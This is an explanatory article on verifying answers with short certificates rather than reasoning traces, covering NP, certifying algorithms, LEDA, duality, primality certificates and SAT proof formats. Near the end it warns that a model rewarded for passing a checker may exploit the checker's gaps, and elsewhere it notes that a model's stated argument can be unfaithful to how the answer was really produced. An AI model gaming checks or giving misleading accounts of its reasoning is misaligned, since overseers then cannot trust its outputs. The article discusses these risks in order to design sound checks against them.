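# Checking AI answers with short certificates instead of reasoning traces

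## Answers, certificates and reasoning traces

In computer science, a certificate is data that accompanies an answer and lets a simple program confirm that the answer is right, regardless of what produced it. Researchers developed the idea for mathematical proofs and for software that might contain bugs. It applies equally well to language models, AI systems that write text in reply to questions, because they can phrase a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Many models also write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. A user can decide whether to believe the answer by reading those pages or by checking a certificate, which is often much shorter.

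Suppose a user asks a model for a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051 itself. The model answers 83 and supplies a second number, 97. The user multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051, which proves that 83 is a factor. The model also gives a page of reasoning, which includes the claim that 8,051 equals 90² − 8². That claim is false, since 90² − 8² is 8,036, and those two squares would lead to 82 and 98 rather than 83 and 97. The error doesn't affect the multiplication, so the user can check the answer without reading the reasoning.

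Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls being asked to factor 8,051 in a school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes allowed and before pocket calculators existed. Dividing by one prime after another works, but it takes 23 divisions because 83 is the 23rd prime. It is quicker to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which splits into (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Pomerance lost time looking for the trick and did not solve the problem. Both methods give the same factor, and as he says of factoring methods in general, an assertion that d divides n "may be easily checked" however the method found d.

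### The parts of a check

The *claim* is the statement being tested, here that 83 is a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051. It consists of a question and a proposed answer. The *certificate*, often called a witness, is the number 97. The *checker* is the fixed procedure that reads the question, answer and certificate and then accepts or rejects. The *prover* is the untrusted party that supplies the answer and certificate, here the model. In the literature on interactive proofs, where the prover and checker exchange several messages, the checker is called the verifier.

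A checker for factors must confirm that the answer multiplied by the certificate equals the number in the question, and that the answer lies strictly between 1 and that number. Without the second test, a model asked to factor 8,051 could answer 1, supply 8,051 as the certificate, and pass. The *formal statement* is the version of the question that the checker tests, written in a precise language. If its author leaves out a condition, the checker won't test for it.

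A useful checker is both sound and complete, which *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2025) treats as requirements on any notion of proof. *Soundness* means that no certificate, whoever wrote it, makes the checker accept a false claim. Checkers that use randomness relax this to a small stated probability of error. For example, 8,053 is prime, so the checker rejects any claim that it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, however persuasive the model's explanation. *Completeness* means that every true claim has some certificate that the checker accepts. If one number is a factor of another, the quotient is such a certificate. Neither property is much use alone, because a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

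Completeness guarantees that a correct answer has a certificate, but not that the prover can find it. A rejection therefore shows only that this particular certificate was invalid, whereas an acceptance establishes the claim. For example, if the model correctly answers 83 but miscopies the certificate as 96, the product is 7,968 and the checker rejects the answer.

### Short certificates and the class NP

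Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has a name for the yes/no questions whose yes-answers have short certificates: NP. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class by a checking relation R. A class of questions belongs to NP when there are a fixed number k and a polynomial-time test R such that, for every question x,

x is a yes-instance ⇔ there is a w with |w| ≤ |x|ᵏ such that R(x, w) accepts.

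Here |x| is the length of the question in symbols, |w| is the length of the certificate, and a yes-instance is a question whose true answer is yes. Read from left to right, the line is completeness, meaning every yes-instance has an acceptable w. Read from right to left, it is soundness, meaning only yes-instances have one. Cook's example is the question of whether a number a is composite, meaning it has a factor other than 1 and itself. His R(a, b) accepts when 1 < b < a and b divides a, so the factor b is the certificate. In the opening case, the model gave the factor as its answer, and the extra 97 only saved the user a division.

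"Short" means that the certificate's length stays below some fixed power of the question's length, and "efficient" means that the number of steps the checker takes does too. The question's length can be far smaller than the numbers in it, since a 260-digit number has length 260. Checking two 130-digit factors of such a number by school multiplication takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 products of single digits, whereas finding them by trial division might require trying candidates up to about 10¹³⁰. Complexity theorists use polynomial growth as a stand-in for "feasible", but Cook warns against taking this literally, because a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even for n = 10. The convention has held up well for problems that arise naturally, though anyone building a checker still has to look at the actual running time.

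The definition does not require that finding w be hard. If a program can answer a question quickly without a certificate, the question is in the class P. It is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Whether a number is composite is a question in P, and a computer can answer it quickly without finding a factor. Finding a factor is a separate task, and no published algorithm does it in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. This task can also be broken into yes/no questions of the form "does b have a factor smaller than a?" Repeated halving locates the smallest prime factor in about log₂ b such questions, or about 13 for 8,051.

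Factoring is believed to be hard, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reported rumours that an AI laboratory had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced one, and the best-known source of the rumour had struck out his own comment. Such an algorithm would make the certificate less useful, because users could find the factors themselves, but the checker would be just as sound.

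Goldreich gives an example with several unknowns, in which the problem is to decide whether the conditions x + y + z = 2, x − y ≥ 0, 2y + z ≤ 2 and z ≤ 1 have a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The values x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 certify that they do, and anyone can check this by substituting them into the four conditions. With 100 conditions in 100 variables, finding a solution seems infeasible, but checking one still takes only substitution and arithmetic. A claim that no solution exists, like the claim that 8,053 has no factor, needs a different kind of certificate, because one set of values cannot prove it.

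Factoring large numbers shows how much harder an answer can be to find than to check. RSA is an encryption scheme whose public keys contain the product of two large primes, and in 1991 the company behind it published a list of such products as a challenge. Factoring the 250-digit entry, completed in 2020, took 2,700 years of computing on powerful processor cores, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of the 260-digit entry, RSA-260, and credited "good old paper and pencil". In *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Scientific American doubted this and presumed that he had tried primes at random, but noted that anyone could confirm the factor with a single division. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* printed the number and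 both primes in full.

Lu explained his method six days after the post. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he ran a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, on graphics processors for about 4,900 processor-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000, and that AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. Until then, the public had only a joke and a wrong guess about the method, but the factor was already beyond dispute.

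### Four ways to check an answer

Most questions people ask models do not come with a checker, so users and developers rely on other methods. The table compares the common ones by what the user must trust and the resources each one takes.

| Way of checking | What the user has to trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an answer key | The source of the stored answer, and the rule that decides whether two answers match | Almost nothing per answer, but someone must solve each question beforehand |
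| Read the reasoning trace | The reader's ability to notice a wrong step | Skilled attention for every answer, or a model's judgement with its errors |
| Rerun the computation | The second run, and its independence from the first | About as much as solving the problem again |
| Check a certificate | The checker, and the argument that acceptance implies the claim | One run of the checker, plus the prover's work in producing the certificate |

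An *answer key* is a stored correct answer that is compared with a model's answer. Software testing works the same way. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes it as running a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known, either through human effort or from another program believed to be correct. An answer key can therefore cover only questions that somebody has already answered, so no key could have included the factors of RSA-260 before September 2026. A key can also omit correct answers. If it lists only 83 as a factor of 8,051, an answer of 97 will be marked wrong even though it is equally good.

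A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before or with its answer. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) count line-by-line inspection of a model's output among the most trusted checks, but also among the most laborious. Automatic substitutes, such as another model's critique, are fast but noisy. The paper proves that if the fast check's score is calibrated, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, an optimal policy accepts answers above one threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and uses the laborious check for the rest. This saves labour, but answers accepted on the fast score alone can still be wrong. A trace can also mislead a reader about a correct answer. In the opening case, a careful reader who finds 90² − 8² in the trace may well reject a correct factor.

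Rerunning a computation guards against accidents such as a hardware fault, but it does little against a flaw that both runs share. For RSA-260, it would also take another 4,900 processor-days. People use a similar method with language models, called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. That answer can still be wrong if the model makes a systematic error.

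With a certificate, the user need not trust or even understand the program that found the answer. The checker is usually far simpler, "yet it is all the user has to trust" (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*). McConnell and colleagues add that, besides being simple, the check must rest on an argument the user can follow, showing why an accepted certificate proves the answer correct. For factors, this argument is the definition of divisibility. The user does not need to know how the prover found the certificate, or why one exists for every true claim.

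Certificates have drawbacks. Many problems have no suitable certificate yet, and when a certificate fails, the user has no answer. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, an essay by a specialist in formal verification, compares this to a program that crashes. Asking the model again until a certificate passes may take a very long time or never succeed, and a system steering an aircraft through bad weather may have no safe action to fall back on while it waits. A user who can wait is usually better off with no answer than with an undetected error.

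### When the reasoning is itself the certificate

Some reasoning can serve as a certificate. A formal proof is a sequence of lines in a precise language, each of which is either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list. The difference-of-squares argument, written out in this manner, runs:

1. 90² = 8,100 (arithmetic)
2. 7² = 49 (arithmetic)
3. 90² − 7² = 8,051 (arithmetic, from lines 1 and 2)
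4. a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) for all whole numbers a and b (an established theorem)
5. 90² − 7² = 83 × 97 (line 4, with a = 90 and b = 7)
6. 8,051 = 83 × 97 (from lines 3 and 5)

A program can check that each line in the list is correctly labelled. Cook notes that programs can recognise formal proofs in time polynomial in the proof's length. The formal proof is therefore both a trace, because it sets out a chain of reasoning, and a certificate, because a fixed procedure tests every step. In the opening case, the false line about 90² − 8² did no harm because the certificate was separate from the reasoning. If the same line appeared in the formal proof, the checker would reject the whole proof, even though the factor is right.

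Ordinary prose has no fixed list of rules against which to check each step. "8,051 is just under 8,100, so a difference of squares looks promising" is a sensible remark and a good guide to the solution, but no formal rule licenses it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) models a trace as a finite sequence of steps and runs a verifier on the first step, then the first two, and so on. This assumes that one can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. A person or a trained model can often do this well, but their verdicts carry no guarantee comparable to that of a formal proof, where one can show from the rules themselves that acceptance implies truth, provided the starting points are true. The essay on decision-making systems similarly concludes that natural-language traces do not give strong guarantees, and that efforts to move them into formal languages converge on formal proof.

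A user might want to know three things about an answer and the text around it. *Correctness* is whether the answer is true of the question asked. *Validity* is whether the steps of a stated argument follow from one another. *Faithfulness* is whether a stated explanation describes what produced the answer. A reply can be correct and valid without being faithful. For example, Pomerance's anecdote has been in print since 1996, and a model might have memorised 83 × 97 from it and then written out the six lines above. Its answer would be correct and its argument valid, but the argument would be a false account of where the answer came from.

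## Certificates for computed answers

An ordinary program returns only an answer. If asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, it prints 21, and the user must either believe it or recalculate it. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an answer y together with a certificate w, which shows that y is correct for x. In this example, the certificate is the pair of numbers −3 and 7, which the user can use to check the answer with pencil and paper.

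### Greatest common divisors

The checker tests that the answer is positive, that it divides both numbers, and that the certificate's two numbers combine the inputs into the answer:

- 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21
- −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21

The divisions show that 21 is a common divisor, and the equation shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number d that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides −3 × 1071 and 7 × 462, so it divides their sum, 21, and cannot exceed 21.

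The check needs both divisibility and the equation. Divisibility rules out answers that are too large, such as 42, which satisfies an equation of the right kind (−6 × 1071 + 14 × 462 = 42) but doesn't divide 1071. The equation rules out answers that are too small, such as 7, which divides both inputs but isn't the greatest number that does. The check also needs to test that the answer is positive, because −21 divides both inputs and equals 3 × 1071 − 7 × 462.

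Euclid's ancient method finds the answer by repeated division: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 with nothing left over. Reading the steps backwards gives the certificate:

21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462) = −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462.

The extended version of Euclid's algorithm computes these coefficients as it runs, so producing the certificate takes little extra computation. The user doesn't need to know how the coefficients were found, and another method might return 19 and −44, which work equally well. Researchers have trained a language model to supply such coefficients with its answers.

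### What makes a good certificate

McConnell and colleagues call the checker's test a witness predicate, W(x, y, w). In the example, x is the pair (1071, 462), y is 21 and w is the pair (−3, 7). They ask for two things. Deciding whether W(x, y, w) holds must be trivial, and there must be a simple proof that, for every x, y and w,

W(x, y, w) ⇒ y is a correct answer for x.

"Trivial" and "simple" are not mathematical terms, and McConnell and colleagues accept that what counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste. The two requirements still exclude some bad designs. Suppose w is a complete record of the program's run, and W tests whether each step follows the program's instructions. This is easy to check, but it proves the answer correct only if the program is correct, which is what the user doubts. Alternatively, W could decide directly whether y is right, without using w. Then the proof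 is trivial, but the checker has to solve the original problem.

McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying. The certificate consists of the program's text, that proof and a record of the run. They admit that this is impractical, since people use certificates when they can't get such a proof, but the result encourages them to look for more natural certificates.

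Some predicates prove the answer only for inputs that meet a stated condition. Binary search, a fast way to look up a number in a sorted list, can certify that 5 is absent from the ascending list 2, 4, 7, 9 with the neighbours 4 and 7. In the list 2, 9, 5, 7, the neighbours 2 and 9 pass the same test even though 5 is present. Checking that a list is sorted requires reading all of it, which would remove the speed advantage of binary search. The user therefore has to know from elsewhere that the list is sorted.

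### The planarity test in LEDA

Certifying algorithms became a practical programming method because of a bug. In 1989 the computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building LEDA, the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms. From 1991 it included a planarity test, which decides whether a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) can be drawn on a flat surface without crossings. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings.

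It took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find the error. The algorithm was well known and had been proved correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it. When the program answered "planar", it supplied an embedding, which describes how to draw the graph, but it gave no evidence for the answer "non-planar". According to McConnell and colleagues, users had been willing to accept that answer without evidence partly because they knew the algorithm was correct.

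The missing certificate came from Kuratowski's theorem, which dates from the early twentieth century. Every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines: five points that are all joined to each other, or three points that are each joined to the same three others. To trust the certificate, a user only has to see that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings. For five points this follows from Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2, where n, m and f are the numbers of points, lines and regions in a connected drawing without crossings, counting the region outside it. Five points and ten lines would need seven regions. But each region has at least three lines on its border and each line borders at most two regions, so there can be at most six. The user doesn't need the harder half of Kuratowski's theorem, that every non-planar graph contains such a pattern,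 though it matters to the programmer who has to find one.

Mehlhorn and Näher considered the known fast methods for finding the pattern too complicated to implement. By 1994 they had a slow, simple method that takes each line in turn and deletes it if the rest of the graph is still non-planar. This method calls the planarity test, so a bug in that test could produce a wrong pattern, but a correct checker would reject it. They later developed a fast method.

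From about 1995 they applied the idea across the library, and Mehlhorn claims they were the first to make it the design principle of a large library. The checkers were short. For maximum matching, which pairs up as many points as possible along the lines of a graph, the program has 280 lines of code and the checker has 26. For planarity, the program has 900 lines and the checker has 130. Writing checkers also exposed hidden assumptions, including one program's assumption that no point in the graph is isolated.

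*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010, nobody had found an error in any of LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy commercial and academic use. This is partly the developers' own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of certificates from the effect of careful rewriting. But users could run a checker after every call, which gave them many chances to catch an error.

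### The best solution to a linear program

In an optimisation problem, anyone can check that a proposed solution obeys the rules. It is harder to show that no other solution is better. Linear programs, in which the quantity to optimise and all the constraints are simple weighted sums, have a neat certificate for this. Take the problem:

maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

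The proposed answer is x = 3, y = 1. Substituting these values gives 4, 6 and 3 on the left of the three constraints, so the point is allowed, and it yields 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. The certificate is a list of multipliers for the constraints: 2, 0 and 1. Twice the first constraint is 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the third, x ≤ 3, gives

3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every allowed point satisfies this inequality, so none can exceed 11. This proves the bound for infinitely many points without checking any of them.

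For multipliers u₁, u₂ and u₃, the checker tests that none is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It then tests that u₁ + u₂ + u₃ ≥ 3 and u₁ + 3u₂ ≥ 2, so that the combined constraint has at least as much x and y as the quantity to maximise. Since x and y are not negative,

3x + 2y ≤ (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)x + (u₁ + 3u₂)y ≤ 4u₁ + 6u₂ + 3u₃.

Finally, the checker confirms that the bound on the right equals the value at the proposed point. The inequality that gives this bound is called weak duality. Strong duality, which is harder to prove, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the problem has an optimum.

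Other multipliers can work too. Two-thirds of the second constraint plus seven-thirds of the third also gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. Three times the first constraint gives only 3x + 2y ≤ 12, which does not rule out a value of 11.5. This bound still proves that the proposed answer is within 1 of the best possible.

Commercial solvers usually calculate with rounded decimals, so the value and the bound they report may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem, in which the solver also reports which constraints determine the solution, here x + y = 4 and x = 3. A checker can use these constraints to recompute the point in exact fractions and to recover the multipliers by solving u₁ + u₃ = 3 and u₁ = 2. The solver then needs rounded arithmetic only to find the solution, because the checker does the proof in exact arithmetic.

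Checking the constraints alone can catch serious errors. McConnell and colleagues report that Mathematica 4.2, a widely used mathematics program, returned 2 as the minimum of x subject to x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into x = 1 shows that the answer is wrong.

### Prime numbers

A factor proves that a number is composite. In 1903 Frank Cole showed the American Mathematical Society a factorisation of 2⁶⁷ − 1 by working out 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 by hand, without saying a word. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Pratt showed in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) that primes also have short certificates, although checking one takes more work than a single multiplication.

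To certify that 31 is prime, the prover supplies a base, 3, and the prime factors of 30, which are 2, 3 and 5. The checker confirms that 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and computes four remainders:

| Power of 3 | Remainder on division by 31 | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 3³⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 3¹⁵ (30 ÷ 2) | 30 | not 1 |
| 3¹⁰ (30 ÷ 3) | 25 | not 1 |
| 3⁶ (30 ÷ 5) | 16 | not 1 |

Let d be the first exponent for which 3ᵈ leaves remainder 1. The remainders repeat after that, so d divides 30. If d were less than 30, it would divide 15, 10 or 6, and one of the last three rows would show a 1. So d is 30, and the powers 3¹ to 3³⁰ leave 30 different remainders. None of them is 0, so they are the numbers from 1 to 30 in some order. None of them shares a factor with 31, because otherwise 3 would share one too, and 3³⁰ could not leave remainder 1. Therefore no number from 2 to 30 divides 31.

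This argument fails if the listed factors are not really prime. Suppose a prover claims that 15 is prime, gives the base 4, and lists 14 as the only prime factor of 14. The tests pass, because 4¹⁴ leaves remainder 1 on division by 15 and 4¹ does not. Pratt's certificate therefore includes a certificate for every factor it lists, and for their factors in turn, until it reaches 2:

- 31, with base 3 and 30 = 2 × 3 × 5
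  - 2, accepted without further proof
  - 3, with base 2 and 2 = 2: 2² leaves 1 on division by 3, and 2¹ leaves 2
  - 5, with base 2 and 4 = 2 × 2: 2⁴ leaves 1 on division by 5, and 2² leaves 4

The false claim about 15 now fails, because 14 has no certificate.

Certificates stay short despite the recursion because the factors shrink quickly. Pratt proved that a certificate for p, written in his proof system, needs at most 4 log₂ p lines. For 31 it takes 14 lines, and the bound allows 19. The checker can compute the powers by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each step. Pratt showed that the total work grows only slightly faster than the cube of the number of digits in p.

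The same method certifies that 8,053 is prime. The base is 2, and 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵² by 8,053 leaves a remainder of 1, while the exponents 4,026, 2,684, 732 and 132 give remainders of 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. Short certificates that 3, 11 and 61 are prime complete the proof. However, producing such a certificate for a prime p requires the factors of p − 1, which may be very hard to find when p is large.

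### Several certificates for sorting

A single task can have several kinds of certificate, which divide the work differently between prover and checker. Suppose a program sorts the list 5, 2, 9, 2 and returns 2, 2, 5, 9. The checker must confirm that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. McConnell and colleagues call forgetting the second test a common pitfall, because without that test a program that always returned 1, 2, 3, 4 would pass.

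Checking the order takes one pass through the list. Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that comparing the contents is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program helps. They have the program return a permutation, which says where each output number stood in the input. In this example the permutation is 2, 4, 1, 3, so the first output number came from position 2, the next from position 4, and so on. The checker looks up each position, compares the numbers, and marks the position as used. Without the marks, the false output 2, 5, 9, 9 would pass with the positions 2, 1, 3, 3, which count the single 9 twice.

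| Certificate | Extra work for the prover | Work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | One pass for the order, then about as much work as sorting |
| A list of every swap | Record each swap, which can mean 499,500 entries for 1,000 numbers in a simple method such as bubble sort | Repeat all the swaps, then one pass for the order |
| A permutation | Move a position label along with each number | Two passes, and one mark per number |

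The permutation is the best choice here because it requires little work from the prover and makes the check fast. A checker can also work without a certificate if the user accepts a small chance of error. Deavours implemented such a checker using hash functions, which reduce data to short fingerprints.

Namjoshi and Zuck use bubble sort as their example, but the permutation test depends only on the definition of sorting, so the same checker works for every sorting program.

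### Proving the checker correct

A checker is a program and may have bugs. Because it is small, its developers can often use software tools to prove it correct, even when the program it checks is far too complicated for that. Alkassar and colleagues divide the task into two proofs. One shows that the witness predicate implies a correct answer, which for greatest common divisors is the short argument about d. The other shows that, given a legitimate input, the checker always stops, accepts when W(x, y, w) holds, and rejects when it doesn't. Once both proofs are complete, each accepted answer comes with a formal guarantee of correctness.

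When they tried this on LEDA's checker for maximum matching, they found that it never tested whether the lines in the proposed matching belonged to the graph. Take three points A, B and C, with lines A–B and B–C. At most one pair can be matched, since both lines use B, and the certificate proves this limit. The checker would accept the "matching" A–C, which has the right size but uses a line that doesn't exist. Abdulaziz and colleagues say that the developers had apparently taken this condition for granted. The code fit on one page, and Mehlhorn had argued that such checkers were too simple to need a proof.

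Verifying the checkers also took effort. Mehlhorn and a colleague tried and failed around 2000, and the successful work ran from 2011 to 2014. It covered hand-made translations of the checkers for connectivity, matching and non-planarity rather than LEDA's original C++ code, so a translation error could mean that a proof did not apply to the program in use. The team estimated that verifying the full matching program would take several person-years. By 2019, Abdulaziz and colleagues had largely finished verifying the algorithm behind it, which shows that full verification is possible but slow.

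Namjoshi and Zuck compare two ways to check a step in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Proving one 1,000-line step correct took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making such a step certify its own output took 200 extra lines of code and three person-weeks. Certification gives a weaker guarantee because it covers only the runs that take place, but those are the runs whose output people use.

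In *A Formalization of Pratt's Primality Certificates* (2025), Wimmer and Noschinski use Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, to show that a number is prime exactly when it has a valid Pratt certificate. They also prove a limit on the certificate's size. In November 2024, they updated the online entry for this work, *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (2013), adding a command for checking certificates in bulk and verifying primes from two cryptographic standards.

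### Certificates from an untrusted model

A sound checker's guarantee holds for every possible certificate w, so it doesn't depend on which program produced w. Alkassar and colleagues write that how the answer and certificate came about is "of no concern to the user".

McConnell and colleagues had buggy programs in mind, but they note that the same reasoning applies to programs that someone has tampered with, programs on remote computers, and programs whose code is secret. If the checker accepts a tampered program's certificate, the answer is still correct. All of these concerns apply to language models. Users may have no access to a model's internal workings, and its developers have no proof that its answers are correct, but a user with a sound checker doesn't need such a proof.

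A certifying algorithm must produce an acceptable certificate for every legitimate input, whereas a model may fail on many. These failures make the model less useful but leave the checker just as sound. Namjoshi and Zuck describe the extreme case of deciding whether a given program ever stops. A number of steps can serve as the certificate, since the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. No method can decide for every program whether such a number exists, but a heuristic guess that passes the test still proves that the program stops.

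An untrusted prover also makes gaps in the checker more dangerous. A bug in an ordinary program is unlikely to produce the particular wrong answers that a checker overlooks, such as −21 or a matching with an invented line, but a model rewarded for passing the checker may well find them. The checker must also read the question from a copy that the prover cannot alter, a precaution that McConnell and colleagues recommend even for ordinary programs. Otherwise the prover could replace 1071 and 462 with an easier pair and supply a valid certificate for the wrong question.

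## Certificates that no solution exists

Some claims that something doesn't exist have short certificates. Pratt's certificate proves that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, and the multipliers for a linear program prove that no allowed point is better than the proposed one. Each relies on a theorem about its kind of problem. For many other problems, nobody knows how to certify that there is no solution with a certificate that is always short, and most researchers doubt that it's possible.

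The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. A Boolean variable is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable such as a or its negation ¬a, which is true when a is false. A *clause* joins literals with "or", written ∨, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true at once. Take the formula

(a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ c).

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula, and anyone can confirm this by finding a true literal in each clause. Adding a fourth clause, (¬a ∨ ¬c), makes the formula unsatisfiable, but seeing this assignment fail doesn't show that the other seven fail too. A checker could try all eight, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, far too many to try.

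The same gap appears with networks. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023) point out in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification* that an explicit relabelling is easy to verify, but a program's claim that none exists is not. Sometimes a visible difference proves that no relabelling exists. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but only the pair contains a triangle. For harder cases, Banković and colleagues have the program convert each network to a standard form, which is the same for two networks exactly when they are isomorphic. The program also writes a certificate showing that it computed each form correctly.

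### The class co-NP

NP contains the yes/no questions whose yes-answers have short certificates, and *co-NP* contains those whose no-answers do. For example, "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in co-NP, because a satisfying assignment certifies the answer no. Some questions are in both classes, such as "Does b have a factor greater than 1 and smaller than a?" Such a factor certifies yes, and a complete list of b's prime factors certifies no if each is at least a and comes with a Pratt certificate.

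If NP and co-NP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could verify in polynomial time. The converse also holds, because any question in co-NP can be translated efficiently into whether some formula is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because a fast program for any yes-or-no question also answers the opposite question if its output is reversed. If they are right, then for any efficient checker, no polynomial in the formula's length bounds the certificate length for all unsatisfiable formulas. This limit concerns the worst cases, and many unsatisfiable formulas still have short certificates.

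### A refutation in two lines

The four-clause formula is one of them. Its certificate, called a refutation, consists of the clause a followed by the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can never be true. The checker tests each clause in the certificate by assuming that all its literals are false and then applying *unit propagation*, which makes a clause's remaining literal true whenever all its other literals are false. If this leaves every literal in some clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the proposed clause must hold.

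| Line | Assumption | Unit propagation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a is false | (a ∨ b) makes b true, which leaves (a ∨ ¬b) with no true literal | Accept, and add a to the formula |
| Empty clause | None | a is true, (¬a ∨ c) makes c true, which leaves (¬a ∨ ¬c) with no true literal | Accept: the formula has no solution |

Suppose we remove the clause (¬a ∨ ¬c), which makes the formula satisfiable, and a prover submits the same two lines. The first line passes. On the second, the checker derives a and c, finds no conflict, and rejects the certificate.

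For the full formula, the checker also rejects a certificate that contains only the empty clause. Every clause in the formula has two literals, so propagation never starts. The claim is true, but the certificate omits a step that the checker can't supply. A more powerful checker could fill some gaps, but *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) notes that deciding in general whether adding a clause is safe is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. Proof formats therefore allow only steps that a checker can test quickly.

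### The RUP and DRAT formats

Clauses that pass this test are called RUP clauses, for *reverse unit propagation*. An older rule, *resolution*, combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation, so (x ∨ A) and (¬x ∨ B) give (A ∨ B). In the example, the first two clauses give a, the last two give ¬a, and together these give the empty clause. This takes three steps rather than two because one RUP line can stand for a sequence of resolution steps, as *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains.

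SAT solvers, programs that search for satisfying assignments, can produce RUP lines with little extra work. A modern solver guesses some values, propagates them, and learns a clause when it reaches a conflict. The clause rules out the guesses responsible. If the solver guesses that a is false in the example, it learns the clause a. Unit propagation can confirm the learned clauses, so the solver only has to log them. Resolution proofs require more work. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), the organisers of the main contest for these programs dropped resolution formats because entrants found such proofs too complicated to produce and too large to store.

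The contest adopted DRAT, which Heule (2016) defines in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*. A DRAT file writes variables as numbers, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with 0. If a, b and c are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the two-line certificate is "1 0" followed by "0". The checker starts with the original formula and updates it after each line of the file. It accepts the certificate if every added clause passes its test and the empty clause appears.

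The D in DRAT stands for deletion. A solver can mark a clause it no longer needs for deletion, which makes later propagation faster. The checker doesn't test deletions, because removing a constraint can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

RAT stands for *resolution asymmetric tautology*, a test that also admits some clauses that don't follow from the formula. The new clause's first literal, l, is the pivot. For every clause D that contains ¬l, the checker joins the new clause to the rest of D and tests the result by unit propagation. If every result passes, making l true turns any solution that violates the new clause into one that satisfies it. Adding the clause may therefore remove some solutions, but never all of them.

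This lets a proof introduce abbreviations. To let a new variable x mean "a and b", the solver adds three clauses:

1. (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) passes because no clause contains ¬x yet.
2. (¬x ∨ a) passes because joining it to the rest of clause 1 gives a clause with both a and ¬a, which is always true.
3. (¬x ∨ b) passes in the same way, with b and ¬b.

Newer formats such as LRAT add hints about which earlier clauses to use, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than finding it with CaDiCaL, a widely used solver.

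### Pigeons and long proofs

Each line of a refutation is easy to check, but there may be far too many lines. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes if each hole holds at most one. To write this as a formula, let pᵢⱼ mean that pigeon i is in hole j. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in some hole, and for each hole and each pair of pigeons, one clause forbids the pair from sharing that hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

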